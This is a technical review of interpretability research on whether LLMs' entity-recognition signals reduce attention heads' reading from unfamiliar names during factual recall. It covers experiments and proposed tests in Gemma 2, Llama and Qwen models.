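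Here *qk*ᵀ is a table of every number in the query multiplied by every number in the key. The subtraction cancels what the two groups share, and a singular value decomposition of the remainder gives the directions in which the head compares the feature.

Lee and colleagues tried this on heads that find items of a given category in a list, such as all the fruits. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the five categories they tested needed only one direction. They then swapped the parts of two items' keys that lay in these five directions, choosing items from different categories. This moved a lot of attention from one item to the other, far more than a swap in five random directions did. Some attention did not move, so the heads also respond to features the method missed.

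The same comparison could use keys from known and unknown entities, but it is hard to hold everything else constant. If the known names were also more famous, shorter and richer in content, the difference between the keys would reflect those properties as well as recognition.

### Changing recognition in the keys alone

The most direct test would change the recognition signal only where an extraction head computes its keys. Let *x* be the vector at an unfamiliar name, *d* the unknown-entity direction and *a* the amount of it that the model has put there. The head would then use

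key = (*x* − *ad*)*K*

value = *xV*

Every other head, and every later layer at the name, would still receive the original *x*. The edit therefore avoids two weaknesses of the steering experiments, which changed the keys and the values together and may have used an unnaturally strong signal.

If the gating view is right, this edit removes the −2 from the score in the invented example, so the attention weight on the unfamiliar player rises from 0.17 to 0.6. If the carrier view is right, the weight doesn't change, because the head never used the unfamiliar-name feature. The reverse edit would add the direction to the keys of a well-known name, in the amount typical of unfamiliar names. If the unfamiliar-name feature weakens attention in normal use, this should lower attention by about as much as the observed difference between familiar and unfamiliar names. A much smaller drop would mean that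 other differences between the names account for most of the observed difference in attention.

An experimenter should keep Gemma 2's rescaling of the vector at its original value, because removing *d* would otherwise slightly enlarge everything else in the key. Editing one head at a time or holding the queries fixed would also be safer, because L18H5 can change the query of L20H3. The test would also need to change other directions that are active on names, as a control that the steering experiments lacked.

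A rise in attention would be strong evidence for a gate, but the absence of a rise would be less conclusive. The model may represent unfamiliarity in several directions, and if only one is removed, the others could still suppress attention. Removing a group of directions, found with contrastive covariances from carefully matched names, would make the test more complete.

No published study appears to have run this test on familiar and unfamiliar entities. The closest are the Aunt Sally experiment and Lee and colleagues' exchange of categories, which both changed keys in the required way, but for other features. The test seems feasible in Gemma 2 2B, since the model and its autoencoders are public and researchers have already identified the recognition latents and the main extraction heads. Because the edit leaves the values unchanged, the same runs would also test whether any extra attention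 retrieves the correct fact.

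## Whether weaker attention prevents recall

Even if recognition lowers a head's attention to an unfamiliar name, the model may still recall the fact. The head might copy enough of it, other heads might supply what is missing, or the fact might reach the final position through the words in between. In the earlier example, a fall in attention from 0.6 to 0.17 prevented the model from recalling the basketball player's sport, but only because a single head supplied it.

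### Blocking attention to the name

The most direct evidence that attention matters for recall comes from Geva and colleagues, who completely blocked attention from the final position to the name. They set the attention scores for every token of the name to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. They did this for all the heads in a window of neighbouring layers, 9 of the 48 in GPT-2 and 5 of the 28 in GPT-J. They moved the window through the model and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed.

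The probability fell by up to 60% when the window covered middle to upper layers. Blocking the words outside the name lowered the probability most in earlier layers, by 35% to 45%.

Some of the 60% drop has little to do with facts about the entity, because many prompts begin with the name, and blocking the first token damages these models whatever that token is. When the researchers left the first position open, the largest drop was 40%. This figure could be too low, because a name at the start of the prompt was then only partly blocked, and a one-token name was not blocked at all.

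Blocking the name's last token caused most of the drop in probability. In GPT-2, it typically lowered the probability by 50% to 100%, while blocking all the others usually left the probability intact.

Blocking the name also reduced the share of prompts for which the answer was the attention output's top word in some layer, from 68.2% to 30.2% in GPT-2 and from 76.7% to 27.8% in GPT-J. Attention therefore still produced the answer for more than a quarter of the prompts without reading the name directly. The heads may have used the question, or later words that already contained information from the name. Geva and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, which they call leakage, and blocked several layers at once to limit it.

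These results show that reading from the name matters, but they don't show that a gate would make the model lose the answer. A 60% drop could take a probability from 0.5 to 0.2. That divides the odds by 4, equivalent to lowering the answer's logit by about 1.4. The answer could still rank first if the remaining probability is spread over many words. The researchers report the change in probability, not how often the answer changed.

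A gate would also rarely cut attention to zero. A head whose weight falls from 0.6 to 0.17 still contributes 28% as much as before. But a gate could affect more layers than one window covers, and wider windows did more damage.

The experiment also covered only two older models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention layers play a large part in recall in Qwen and DeepSeek models, whereas GPT and Llama models depend more on early MLPs. That finding is about how the name's vector acquires facts rather than how later heads read them, but it suggests that the critical layers may differ between models.

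### Several routes through the layers

Hochman and colleagues looked for other ways a fact can become available at the name. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models completed correctly with a single token.

They first looked for the layer at which the name needs no further processing. They copied the name's vector from one layer into all later ones and checked whether the model still answered "German". The earliest layer that passed this test averaged 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

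They then tested which of the earlier layers the model needed. They passed Merkel's name through only some of the layers, and for the skipped layers they substituted vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it could do without the skipped layers. They started the search from the embedding and skipped as many layers as possible at each step.

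When the researchers extended the search into later layers, it found a different set that also produced the answer in 80.1% of cases in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps in the first route | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Average steps in the alternative route | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average layer where the first route ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average layer where the alternative route ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

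The steps include the embedding. The search could easily have missed other routes, so the percentages are lower bounds on redundancy. Hochman and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may never use the later routes unless someone intervenes.

This redundancy offers little protection against an attention gate. It gives the name's vector more than one way to acquire the fact, but attention heads still have to carry the fact to the final position. When the researchers completed the first route but then replaced Merkel's vector with Gates's in all later layers, both models failed more than 99% of the time. This result overstates the damage from weak attention, though, because Gates's vector also supplies a competing answer.

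Another of their tests is more of a problem for the gating view. They gave the later layers Merkel's finished vector but kept Gates's vectors in the earlier layers. Llama failed on 44.5% of the prompts and Qwen on 56.1%, so for many facts the finished vector is not enough for recall. In about half of Llama's first routes and 64% of Qwen's, at least one layer also had to pass information from the name to later positions.

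In about 15% of routes, some of this transfer happens as early as the first layer. A recognition signal that forms in the middle layers, as it does in Gemma 2 2B, would come too late to gate these early transfers. But it is unclear what they carry. They may carry information that helps later heads find or interpret the fact, in which case a gate on those heads could still block the answer.

### Compensation by other heads

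Testing whether a particular head matters is difficult because disabling it can change what other parts of the model do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They replaced one attention layer's output with its outputs from 15 other prompts and measured how later layers' contributions changed.

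In their examples, disabling the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. These two changes can hide the importance of the disabled layer, as an invented example shows.

| Contribution to the answer's logit | Before | After disabling the main attention layer |
|---|---|---|
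| Main attention layer | 3.0 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Late MLPs | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The main layer contributes 3.0 directly to the answer's logit, but disabling it lowers the logit by only 1.4. McGrath and colleagues found the same mismatch for most prompts and layers.

Models similarly compensate for the loss of individual heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text, focusing on the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most. Other parts of the model partly made up for the loss of many heads in later layers.

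*Copy Suppression* (2023) studies a model that has to complete a sentence with one of two names, and describes two ways other heads can compensate when the main copying heads are disabled. Backup heads copy the right name but attend to it only weakly while the main heads are working. When the main heads are disabled, the backup heads attend to the name more and raise its logit. Negative heads lower the logit of a name they attend to. When the main heads are disabled, the negative heads attend to the name less and so lower its logit less.

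If disabling L18H5 in Gemma 2 2B hardly changed an answer, the head could still be important in normal use, because backup heads may compensate for its loss. The result would also provide little evidence about a recognition gate, since the backups can still read from the name when one head is disabled. A signal in the name's vector can reach the keys of every head that attends to the name, including the backups, so it could block a fact even if no single head is essential.

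But if the recognition signal reduces attention only in the main heads, backup heads may still recover the answer. To test this, an experiment would have to change the recognition signal and add up what all heads copy from the name, rather than only measure attention in two extraction heads.

### Which layers can copy a name

He et al. studied how a model copies names from the prompt rather than how it recalls stored facts. They gave Qwen3-8B a name in a sentence such as "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend", then asked for the friend's name. They restricted the layers in which the final position could read from the name.

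In one experiment, the final position could get information from the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 of the model's 36 layers. The model never produced the name when the window was in the first half of the layers. In the second half, success peaked around layer 20, dropped around layer 24 and rose again near the end. The best 12-layer windows came close to full success.

In another experiment, the researchers did the reverse, removing attention to the name in 8 layers at a time. The model failed most often when these layers were just past the middle or at the end. This seems odd, because if either group of layers can copy the name by itself, it should compensate when the other cannot attend to the name. However, the two experiments are not directly comparable, because the first used only one-token names and left out cases where the model gave wrong or garbled answers once the surrounding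 words could not attend to the name.

When the final position could attend to the surrounding words but not to the name in any layer, almost all answers were wrong. Adding a short description, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", produced more correct answers, but most were still wrong. Incorrect descriptions did not help, and neither did "a human".

So to copy a name, the model almost has to attend directly to it. Recall could be more robust to weaker attention because a stored fact doesn't depend on the name's exact spelling. A word such as "physicist" might pick up enough information about Einstein for the model to give his field, even if it can't give his name.

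There is some evidence that factual recall in Gemma 2 2B is robust to weaker attention. Galeone and colleagues found that the model still answered 95% of a small set of easy questions correctly without any attention from layer 17 onwards.

### Training a model to treat a known person as unknown

The interventions described so far blocked attention directly. In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) changed recognition instead. To make a model forget a particular person, they trained it to represent that person's name as if it were unfamiliar.

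They selected latents that were active much more often on known names or much more often on unknown ones, with a difference of more than 40 percentage points. With *z* for the input to a latent before the autoencoder applies its threshold, the training penalty at the last token of the name was

penalty for a known-entity latent = max(0, *z* + 1)

penalty for an unknown-entity latent = max(0, 1 − *z*)

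A known-entity latent with *z* = 3 has a penalty of 4, and an unknown-entity latent with *z* = −2 has a penalty of 3. The known-entity penalty is zero when *z* is −1 or lower, and the unknown-entity penalty is zero when *z* is 1 or higher. At each step, the researchers applied the penalties in one randomly chosen layer and adjusted the model's parameters to reduce them.

The method was tested on 100 people, using the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the correct fact.

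| Questions | Llama, before | Llama, after | Gemma, before | Gemma, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten people, all formats | 81.1 | 46.8 | 80.1 | 57.1 |
| Forgotten people, direct questions | 80.3 | 37.9 | 77.4 | 48.2 |
| Forgotten people, adversarial prompts | 82.4 | 56.3 | 78.2 | 62.6 |
| Other knowledge | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

The models lost many facts about the chosen people and almost none of the other knowledge tested. Their scores on TriviaQA, a general quiz, fell by about 3 points. The method caused more forgetting than any of the alternatives compared, including training the model to make correct text about the person less likely.

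This result shows that changing recognition can make a model stop giving facts it has stored, as the gating view predicts. But none of the main experiments measured attention, so the model may have stopped for a reason other than weaker attention.

The training may have changed the content of the name's vector. Yamashita and colleagues projected the vector at the last token onto the vocabulary, as Geva and colleagues had done, and measured what share of the top 50 tokens were related to the person. For 20 people in Llama, this share fell substantially, especially in the middle and later layers. This was after more intensive training, aimed at suppressing every correct answer, so the drop may be smaller in the models shown in the table. Still, the drop suggests that the heads had less to copy, which fits the carrier view.

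The third view can also explain part of the result. If the model replies that it doesn't know the person, that counts as forgetting because the reply doesn't contain the fact. The adversarial prompts, which try to get around a model's restrictions, recovered more facts than direct questions, so some of the knowledge was still accessible. Measuring attention and the fact's logit before and after training would help distinguish these explanations.

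### Closing the gate and restoring attention

Two experiments would test more directly whether weak attention makes the model fail. The first starts with a known name and adds the unknown-entity signal at a strength typical of unfamiliar names, which should lower attention. It then restores the original attention weights in every head but leaves the vectors that the heads copy as they are in the steered run. The second starts with an unknown name and raises attention to the level that a comparable known name receives.

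| View | Known name: add the signal, then restore attention | Unknown name: raise attention |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition gates attention | The fact's logit falls, then recovers | The true fact gains on its rivals for some names |
| Attention carries what is there | Any fall comes from damaged content and remains | Only generic or irrelevant words gain |
| Recognition decides whether to answer | The fact's logit hardly changes, but a chat model declines | Little changes, and a chat model still declines |

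The first experiment could also show that attention explains only part of the loss. A suitable measure is

recovered share = (logit after restoring − logit with the signal) / (original logit − logit with the signal)

Suppose a head normally adds 3.0 to the logit of "basketball", from an attention weight of 0.6 and content that would add 5 at full attention. If the signal lowers the weight to 0.17 and the content to 4.5, the head adds about 0.76. Restoring the weight raises this to 2.7, a recovered share of 87%. If the signal instead lowers the weight only to 0.55 but the content to 1.4, the head adds 0.77, and restoring the weight raises this only to 0.84, a recovered share of 3%.

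No published study seems to have run this experiment with a recognition signal and stored facts. The closest work, by He and colleagues, is on copying. In two of their five types of prompt, preventing the surrounding words from attending to the name also made the final position attend to it much less in late layers. The model then made mistakes such as answering "Mouse" when it should have picked out "Nobel" from a list. When the researchers restored only the final position's attention to the name, almost all the answers identified the person correctly again.

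This is good evidence that a drop in attention can hide information that is still available. But the information was in the prompt, and an unfamiliar name did not cause the drop.

In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 2 and an OLMo model, each with 7 billion parameters, to forget stored knowledge about well-known concepts such as Harry Potter. They then restored the original attention outputs in five layers at a time and measured how much closer this brought the model's logits to the original model's. On a scale where 1 means complete recovery, the average score rose above 0.3 in both models when the restored layers were in the middle or later part of the network. When they also restored how strongly the MLPs activated their stored content, the score peaked above 0.9.

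Restoring the attention heads' outputs brings back both the original weights and the original content, so even the carrier view would predict some recovery. Separating the effects of the weights from those of the content would require restoring the weights alone.

A training experiment suggests that less attention to the name does not always mean lower accuracy. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts about invented people. When all the facts of one type were new to the model, it attended less to names and its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. They then repeated the training with a penalty for changing the attention outputs. The penalty reduced the loss of accuracy, including on a separate set of questions about real entities, although attention to the names in that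 set fell further than it had without the penalty.

Average attention to a name therefore does not reliably indicate whether the model can still recall the fact. The heads needed for recall may have kept their attention while others lost it, or the penalty may have preserved useful information from other words. The result does not rule out a gate in particular heads, but it is evidence against assuming that any general drop in attention caused a wrong answer.

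### Raising attention to an unknown name

The second experiment has even less precedent. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reports that changing the attention of selected heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share of factual answers from about 30% to about 40% on prompts where the name did not already contain the answer. But the researchers had chosen facts that the model knew and included a competing false answer in the prompts. The change helped the model choose a known fact over a false one, which is different from finding a fact about an unfamiliar entity.

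*Too Late to Recall* (2025) studies LLaVA models, which are language models with added image processing, and finds that they fail to use their early MLPs to recall facts about things shown in pictures. To restore recall, the researchers inserted early MLP outputs from the underlying language model at the entity's position. This repair supplies missing content instead of raising attention, so it doesn't show whether more attention alone would have helped. If recall also fails for unknown names because content is missing, raising attention to them should achieve little.

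A study of unknown names would have to be especially careful about lucky guesses. If researchers select only players about whom the model got every question wrong, its score starts at zero, and any intervention that changes its answers will make some of them right by chance. Suppose there are 1,000 such players and a gate prevents the model from recalling the correct team for 50 of them. If the model otherwise picks at random from 30 teams, raising attention should produce about 82 correct answers, compared with 33 from guessing alone. With only three possible sports, the figures would be 367 and 333, a difference that chance could more easily produce.

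The experimenter should therefore ask for facts that have many possible answers and can't be guessed from the name. As a control, the experimenter could raise attention by the same amount but replace the name's vector with another unknown player's. If the model gives the right team just as often, the extra attention has not retrieved anything about the player in the question.

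## What the recognition signal detects

Gating can keep a model from giving a correct answer only if the gate sometimes closes on names the model has facts about. Whether this happens depends on what the recognition signal tracks. Ferrando and colleagues think the model detects whether an entity is "one it can recall facts about". But the signal could instead track how familiar the name is. The gate would then open for a famous researcher even if the model had never learned the requested fact, and it might close on an obscure player whose birthplace the model has stored. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart because names that appear often in the training text usually appear alongside facts about them.

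### Misspelled names and new songs

The recognition latents respond to more than the individual words of a name. In Gemma 2 2B, one latent is active on the real title "12 Angry Men" and the other on the made-up "20 Angry Men", although every word in both titles is common. Misspelling a name as "Michael Joordan" also switches which latent is active. The same latents distinguish known from unknown players, films, songs and cities. The known entities in these categories have little in common except that the model can answer questions about them, which is some evidence that the latents signal knowledge.

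However, all these comparisons change familiarity along with knowledge. The misspelling may even favour the familiarity interpretation. If the model still completes "Michael Joordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", it has recalled the fact even though an unknown-entity latent is active.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, which they say was in August 2024. The table shows how often each model's top latents were active.

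| Share of new titles on which it was active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent for known entities | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Latent for unknown entities | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The unknown-entity latent was active far more often in all three models, as expected. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some of the titles may overlap with the training data. Song titles often repeat older ones or everyday phrases, which could explain some of the known-entity latents' activity. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the titles activated neither latent, so the pair doesn't sort every name into known or unknown. A song that came out after training is also new to the model in both senses, because the model has learned neither its title nor any facts about it.

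The latents might instead respond to how predictable the last token of a name is. "James" is much easier to predict after "LeBron" than "Brown" is after "Wilson". Being able to finish a name is a form of familiarity that requires no facts about the person. Ferrando and colleagues compared the latents' activity on ordinary web text with the probability the model had given each token. The correlations were between 0.00 and 0.07, which they consider negligible.

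These low numbers are less reassuring than they look, because the latents are active on so few tokens. If a latent is simply on or off, and is on for a share *p* of tokens, then

correlation = difference in average predictability × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

where the difference is between tokens with the latent on and off, in standard deviations. The known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B is active on 0.6% of tokens, so the square root is 0.077. Its correlation of 0.067 implies that the tokens on which it is active are about 0.87 standard deviations more predictable than the rest, which is a large difference. For the unknown-entity latent in the same model, the correlation was 0.000. Predictability could therefore be part of what the first latent tracks, but it doesn't explain the second.

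### Errors in the known and unknown labels

Researchers chose these latents by how well they separated known entities from unknown ones, so errors in the labels could affect which latents they chose. An entity counts as known if the model gets at least two attributes right, even by luck. Suppose a model knows nothing about an entity but guesses each attribute correctly 20% of the time. With three attributes, as for a player, it gets at least two right in about 10% of cases. With six, as for a film, it does so in about 34%. Real guessing rates vary, but the rule clearly counts more lucky guesses as knowledge for some types of entity than for others.

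*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measures how many of 36 language models recognise a given entity. It uses a stricter rule, crediting a model only if it states a specific, correct fact that it could not have guessed or worked out from the prompt. Naming the country of a city with an obviously Polish name would not count.

The opposite error occurs when a model has stored a fact but doesn't produce it when tested. In *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of hidden knowledge in language models, there were an average of 7.2% of questions for which the models never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet ranked it above every incorrect candidate. A test that uses one completion per attribute, scored by string matching, will miss some of this knowledge.

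If these errors are random, they make the two groups more alike and weaken the separation, so they can't have created it. A bigger problem is that most of the known group is both familiar and rich in facts, while most of the unknown group is neither, so a latent that tracks familiarity and one that tracks knowledge would both score well. Familiar names with missing facts and unfamiliar names with stored ones would help distinguish the two.

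### A familiar researcher and the wrong paper

Anthropic's researchers studied a case of the first kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model apologised and said it could not confidently name one.

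On the Batson prompt, two features for unknown names were active and promoted the "can't answer" features, much as in the default refusal for Michael Batkin. None of the known-answer features from the Michael Jordan prompt were active. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, the unknown-name and "can't answer" features weakened and the model invented a paper. The effect grew with the strength of the activation.

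On the Karpathy prompt, several known-answer and known-entity features were active, but more weakly than on the Jordan prompt. Inhibiting them strengthened the unknown-name and "can't answer" features, and with enough inhibition the model declined to answer. Their weak activity had therefore helped the model answer instead of refusing, although it could not name one of Karpathy's papers. The researchers suggest that the model recognised his name and wrongly predicted that it could answer correctly.

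This is good evidence that a signal for a familiar name can be active when the requested fact is missing. But the model had some information about Karpathy, since it produced a paper from his field. The features may have correctly indicated that it had facts about him, even if it lacked this one. The evidence also comes from only two prompts and concerns whether the model declines to answer, not how strongly its attention heads attend to the name.

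Studies with more entities find the same mismatch. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four models from the Polish Bielik family on 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. A linear probe on the residual stream at the end of the question separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly in every model (AUROC of at least 0.99). The models' answers were much less accurate. The table shows the number of famous athletes for whom all five sampled answers were correct, as graded strictly and more leniently by another language model.

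| Model size (parameters) | Probe AUROC, famous or invented | All answers correct, strict | All answers correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 19 | 33 |

The probe separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well as it separated them from invented ones, so it wasn't just detecting odd names. It was much less reliable at predicting which famous athletes a model would describe correctly. The best score with enough athletes in both groups was 0.93, in the largest model. In the smallest model's most evenly split comparison, the score was 0.58, lower than the 0.68 from a run with shuffled labels.

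This suggests that models learn to recognise names well before they learn reliable facts about them. But the smaller models often identified an athlete correctly and then invented achievements, so they had learned some facts. The strict grading also counted some answers as wrong because they were cut off. A probe finds whatever information best separates the groups, which may differ from what the recognition latents respond to.

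### Reading from the name and still getting it wrong

A gate that opens for familiar names should let heads read from the name even when the answer is wrong. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using 12,293 unfinished sentences. In one of their examples, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a city it strongly associates with him.

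For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked attention to the name and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. They called the error associated if the probabilities moved further than the average for correct answers, and unassociated if not. In Llama, 1,406 of the 8,787 errors were associated.

Associated errors mostly involved popular entities. In the least popular third of Cheang and colleagues' popularity categories, 1% of all answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most popular category, the figures were 14% and 34%, so associated errors made up about 29% of its errors.

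Associated errors are defined as those on which blocking attention has a strong effect, so Cheang and colleagues also damaged the vectors at the name and at the final position. This affected associated errors much as it affected correct answers, whereas unassociated errors depended much less on the name. Methods that detect errors from a model's internal states worked well for unassociated errors in Llama (AUROC 0.86 to 0.93) but poorly for associated ones (0.48 to 0.69). When the researchers trained models to decline questions they would otherwise get wrong, the models learned to decline 82% of the questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that led to associated ones.

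So models read from familiar names when they produce wrong answers, as we would expect if they had a familiarity gate. The results don't show that such a gate exists, because the carrier view could also explain them. On that view, a famous name has plenty of content to copy, including misleading associations. The results also don't show that the correct fact was missing in every case, since a stronger candidate answer may have outweighed it.

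### A signal for one fact

Word order limits what a signal at the name can track. In "LeBron James was born in the city of", the vector at "James" can't depend on the words after it, so a recognition latent there has the same activity whether the rest of the sentence is about his birthplace or his team. In "Which sport does LeBron James play?", part of the question comes before the name, so the vector could in principle reflect both the person and the fact requested. But in the unfinished sentences where Ferrando and colleagues measured attention, the signal can't reflect which fact the model will need.

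A head could still respond differently to different questions, because its query depends on the question. The same signal might lower attention a lot for a question about a birthplace and only slightly for one about a sport. That difference would depend on the type of question, not on whether the model has stored this player's birthplace. For attention to depend on whether a particular fact is stored, the name's vector would need a separate signal for each kind of fact. The stored content could provide these signals, as in the Pythia head that attended more to basketball players than to other athletes.

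Signals that depend on the question can appear later in the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues looked for them in Gemma 2B IT, an older chat model, at the last token before its reply. They excluded refusals and searched for latents whose activity differed most between correct and wrong answers. As with the recognition latents, they wanted one that worked across entity types, but they left out players because the model declined almost every question about them.

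The best latent had an AUROC of 73.2, where 50 is chance. In about 73% of random pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, it is more active before the wrong one. In other text, it is active on passages about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The researchers call it an uncertainty latent.

This is moderate evidence that the model has some information about whether it can answer the particular question. But the score combines errors about known and unknown entities, so some of it may still come from recognising the name. A fairer test would compare questions the model gets right and wrong about the same familiar entity. The latent also appears at a position after the name, so it is unlikely to explain weak attention to the name through the key. It could affect attention only through the query, but Ferrando and colleagues tested how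 well it predicts errors and did not test what it causes.

### Why some questions invite more invention

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, found that how often models decline questions about invented entities varies widely with the type of question. This suggests that recognition alone does not decide whether a model answers. The team wrote 200 questions about invented entities for each of 15 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a landmark's country, and put them to chat versions of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They counted any specific answer as invented.

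They suspected that the rate depends on how simply the model represents the relation. To measure this, they took real pairs of entities and answers and fitted one linear map per relation. With *s* for the entity's vector and *o* for the answer's, the map and the linearity score are

predicted *o* = *Ws* + *b*

linearity = average of cos(predicted *o*, *o*) − cos(*s*, *o*)

They fitted *W* and *b* on 75% of the pairs and calculated the score on the rest. If an entity's vector has a cosine of 0.1 with the answer's vector and the map raises this to 0.8, that pair contributes 0.7. In their examples, the country of a landmark scores 0.94 and the chief executive of a company 0.62.

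The more linear a relation was, the more often the models invented an answer. The correlation across the 15 relations ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 in the four models and was 0.58 in a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear map produces a plausible answer for any vector, including one for a landmark that doesn't exist. The model has no such shortcut for a less linear relation, so declining may be easier. Results on real entities fit this explanation, since the models' wrong answers were more often of the right type, such as an actual country, for the more linear relations.

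The explanation also fits how attention heads work, because a head's value and output matrices apply a fixed linear map to the name's vector. But Lu and colleagues did not measure attention, and they acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. Relations also differ in how many plausible answers they have. A model could guess a country from the question alone because there are few countries, whereas a chief executive could have any of very many names.

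*PhantomBench* (2026), a test with invented concepts, also finds that how often models invent answers depends on the question, but the pattern is different. Models often acknowledged that a concept did not exist when asked directly, yet described it when asked what it meant. They invented less when asked for dates and places than for origins or applications, and the paper suggests that models invent more when the question constrains the answer less. If so, one might expect them to invent less when asked for a country than for a chief executive. The two studies used different relations and kinds of entity, so neither explanation is secure, but both show that something other than recognition affects whether a model answers.

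### One switch per entity, with intermediate settings

The attention heads read the residual stream, in which the recognition direction can have any strength. The latents are either active or exactly zero because of a threshold in the autoencoder, not in the language model. Recognition could still work as an all-or-nothing switch for each entity, but the latents' on-off behavior does not show that it does.

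In the earlier invented example, an unknown-entity activity of 25 reduced an attention weight from 0.6 to 0.48. If the effect on the attention score is proportional to the activity, an activity of 50 reduces the weight to 0.36 and an activity of 100 reduces it to 0.17, so a moderately unfamiliar name would partly close the gate.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested whether familiarity varies by degree. The study used the names of 1,200 real Polish people and cities, sorted into ten groups by Wikipedia views, and 240 invented names. In seven models built for Polish or given further training on Polish text, a probe's familiarity score rose with popularity, with average rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In five Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models, the correlations were at most 0.11, although the probes still separated real names from invented ones.

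Training on Polish text seems to be the reason. The correlation was 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 for a version trained further on Polish. This supports the idea that the signal depends on exposure to names, but exposure also teaches the model facts, so the signal could depend on those instead. The correlations also don't fully establish that the signal is graded. The average score would still rise with popularity if each name were simply familiar or unfamiliar and more of the popular names were familiar.

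Brzezinka's steering experiment gives some evidence that intermediate strengths matter. Adding different amounts of a familiarity direction to one layer of Gemma 4 12B changed the refusal rate steadily in both directions, raising it from 24% to 100% for well-known entities and lowering it from 73% to 0% for unknown ones. Each reply is still either an answer or a refusal, so the gradual change is in how many questions cross the threshold between the two. The experiment did not measure attention.

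The evidence best fits a graded signal that covers the entity as a whole and depends at least partly on familiarity. Such a signal could reduce useless reading from unfamiliar names, but it would fail when the model can recall one isolated fact about an obscure person or can't recall one fact about a famous person. Information about whether the model can answer a particular question seems to appear later and be less reliable.

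A training experiment could separate familiarity from knowledge more clearly. Researchers could teach a model two sets of invented names. Names in the first set would appear in many sentences that give no facts about the person, and names in the second would appear in a few sentences that all state the person's birthplace. The known-entity latent would be tracking familiarity if it became active mainly on the first set, and stored facts if it became active mainly on the second. Measuring attention to both sets would then show whether the extraction heads follow the same signal.

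## Other conditions under which heads hold back a known fact

If recognition gates attention, this gating may be one case of a more general ability to withhold stored facts. Researchers have studied four other situations in which a model doesn't give an answer it has stored. An instruction may forbid the answer, the prompt may contradict it, the model may have given it already, or fine-tuning may have trained the model to rely on the question instead of the entity. In each case, the extraction heads could read less from the entity, which would be gating in the strict sense, or they could read as usual while other heads lower the answer's logit.

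The two mechanisms tend to produce different wrong answers. In an invented example, a prompt asks which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in. Full attention to the bridge's name would add 10 to the logit of "California" and 6 to that of "San Francisco", and the question alone gives "Florida" a logit of 2.

| Case | "California" | "San Francisco" | "Florida" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal recall, attention weight 0.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2 |
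| Heads read less, attention weight 0.17 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Other heads subtract 5 from "California" | 1.0 | 3.6 | 2 |

A lower attention weight shrinks everything a head copies from the name by the same factor, so "San Francisco" can't overtake "California", and the model falls back on a guess from the question. Writing against "California" instead leaves the rest of the information about the bridge in place, so the model answers with the next-best association. A gate on the name therefore works well for ignoring everything the model has stored about an entity, but not for blocking one particular answer. Several specialised heads could get around this limit if attention fell in only some of them.

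### An instruction that forbids the answer

In *Forbidden Facts* (2023), Wang, Wang and colleagues told the chat version of Llama 2 7B to answer truthfully in a single word, but never to use one particular word. When they asked where the Golden Gate Bridge is, they forbade the right answer, "California", in one prompt and a wrong one, "Florida", in another. They kept only facts that the model usually got right when they forbade a wrong word, and for which forbidding the right word cut the odds of that answer by a factor of at least 100. On average, the odds fell by a factor of more than 1,000.

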